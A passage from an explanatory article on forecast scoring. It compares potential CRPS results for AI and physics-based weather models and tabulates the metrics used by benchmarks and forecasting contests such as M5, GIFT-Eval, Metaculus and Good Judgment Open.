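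GraphCast had the best potential CRPS for every variable and lead time. Pangu-Weather generally scored better than the physics-based model for pressure and wind but worse for temperature. When the AI models started from the ERA5 reconstruction instead, the temperature ranking depended on which dataset served as the truth, as it did in the comparison of record heat.

In the first WeatherBench, from 2020, physics-based models clearly beat the AI models of the time at forecasting temperature three days ahead, on both RMSE and the potential CRPS. The order of the models changed quickly after that, but the choice of metric had little effect on it.

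At individual locations, the converted single physics-based forecast had a potential CRPS close to the actual CRPS of the centre's ensemble. Its score was slightly better than the ensemble's one day ahead and worse at seven and ten days, when an ensemble adds more. The match suggests that even a simple conversion removes most of the unfair penalty on a point forecast.

### Which scores benchmarks and contests use

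Practice still varies by field, and many benchmarks do not ask for a distribution at all.

| Benchmark or contest | What it scores | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| TabArena and TALENT (data in tables) | Point forecasts | RMSE or a related measure |
| M5 accuracy contest (Walmart sales) | Point forecasts | Scaled squared error |
| M5 uncertainty contest | Nine quantiles | Scaled pinball loss |
| GIFT-Eval (time series) | Point forecasts and nine quantiles | Scaled absolute error and an approximate CRPS |
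| Covid-19 Forecast Hub | Quantiles | Weighted interval score |
| VIEWS 2023/24 (deaths in conflicts) | Samples | CRPS, with the logarithmic score as a complement |
| Metaculus (numerical questions) | Densities | Logarithmic score |
| Good Judgment Open (numerical questions) | Probabilities for ranges | Brier scores averaged over the boundaries between ranges |

The Good Judgment Open method is a constant multiple of the ranked probability score, so it gives credit for near misses, unlike the logarithmic score on Metaculus.

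When time-series benchmarks approximate the CRPS from nine deciles, the point and distribution rankings partly agree by construction. One of the nine terms is the absolute error of the median, which is often also the point forecast, and the neighbouring quantiles tend to move with the median.
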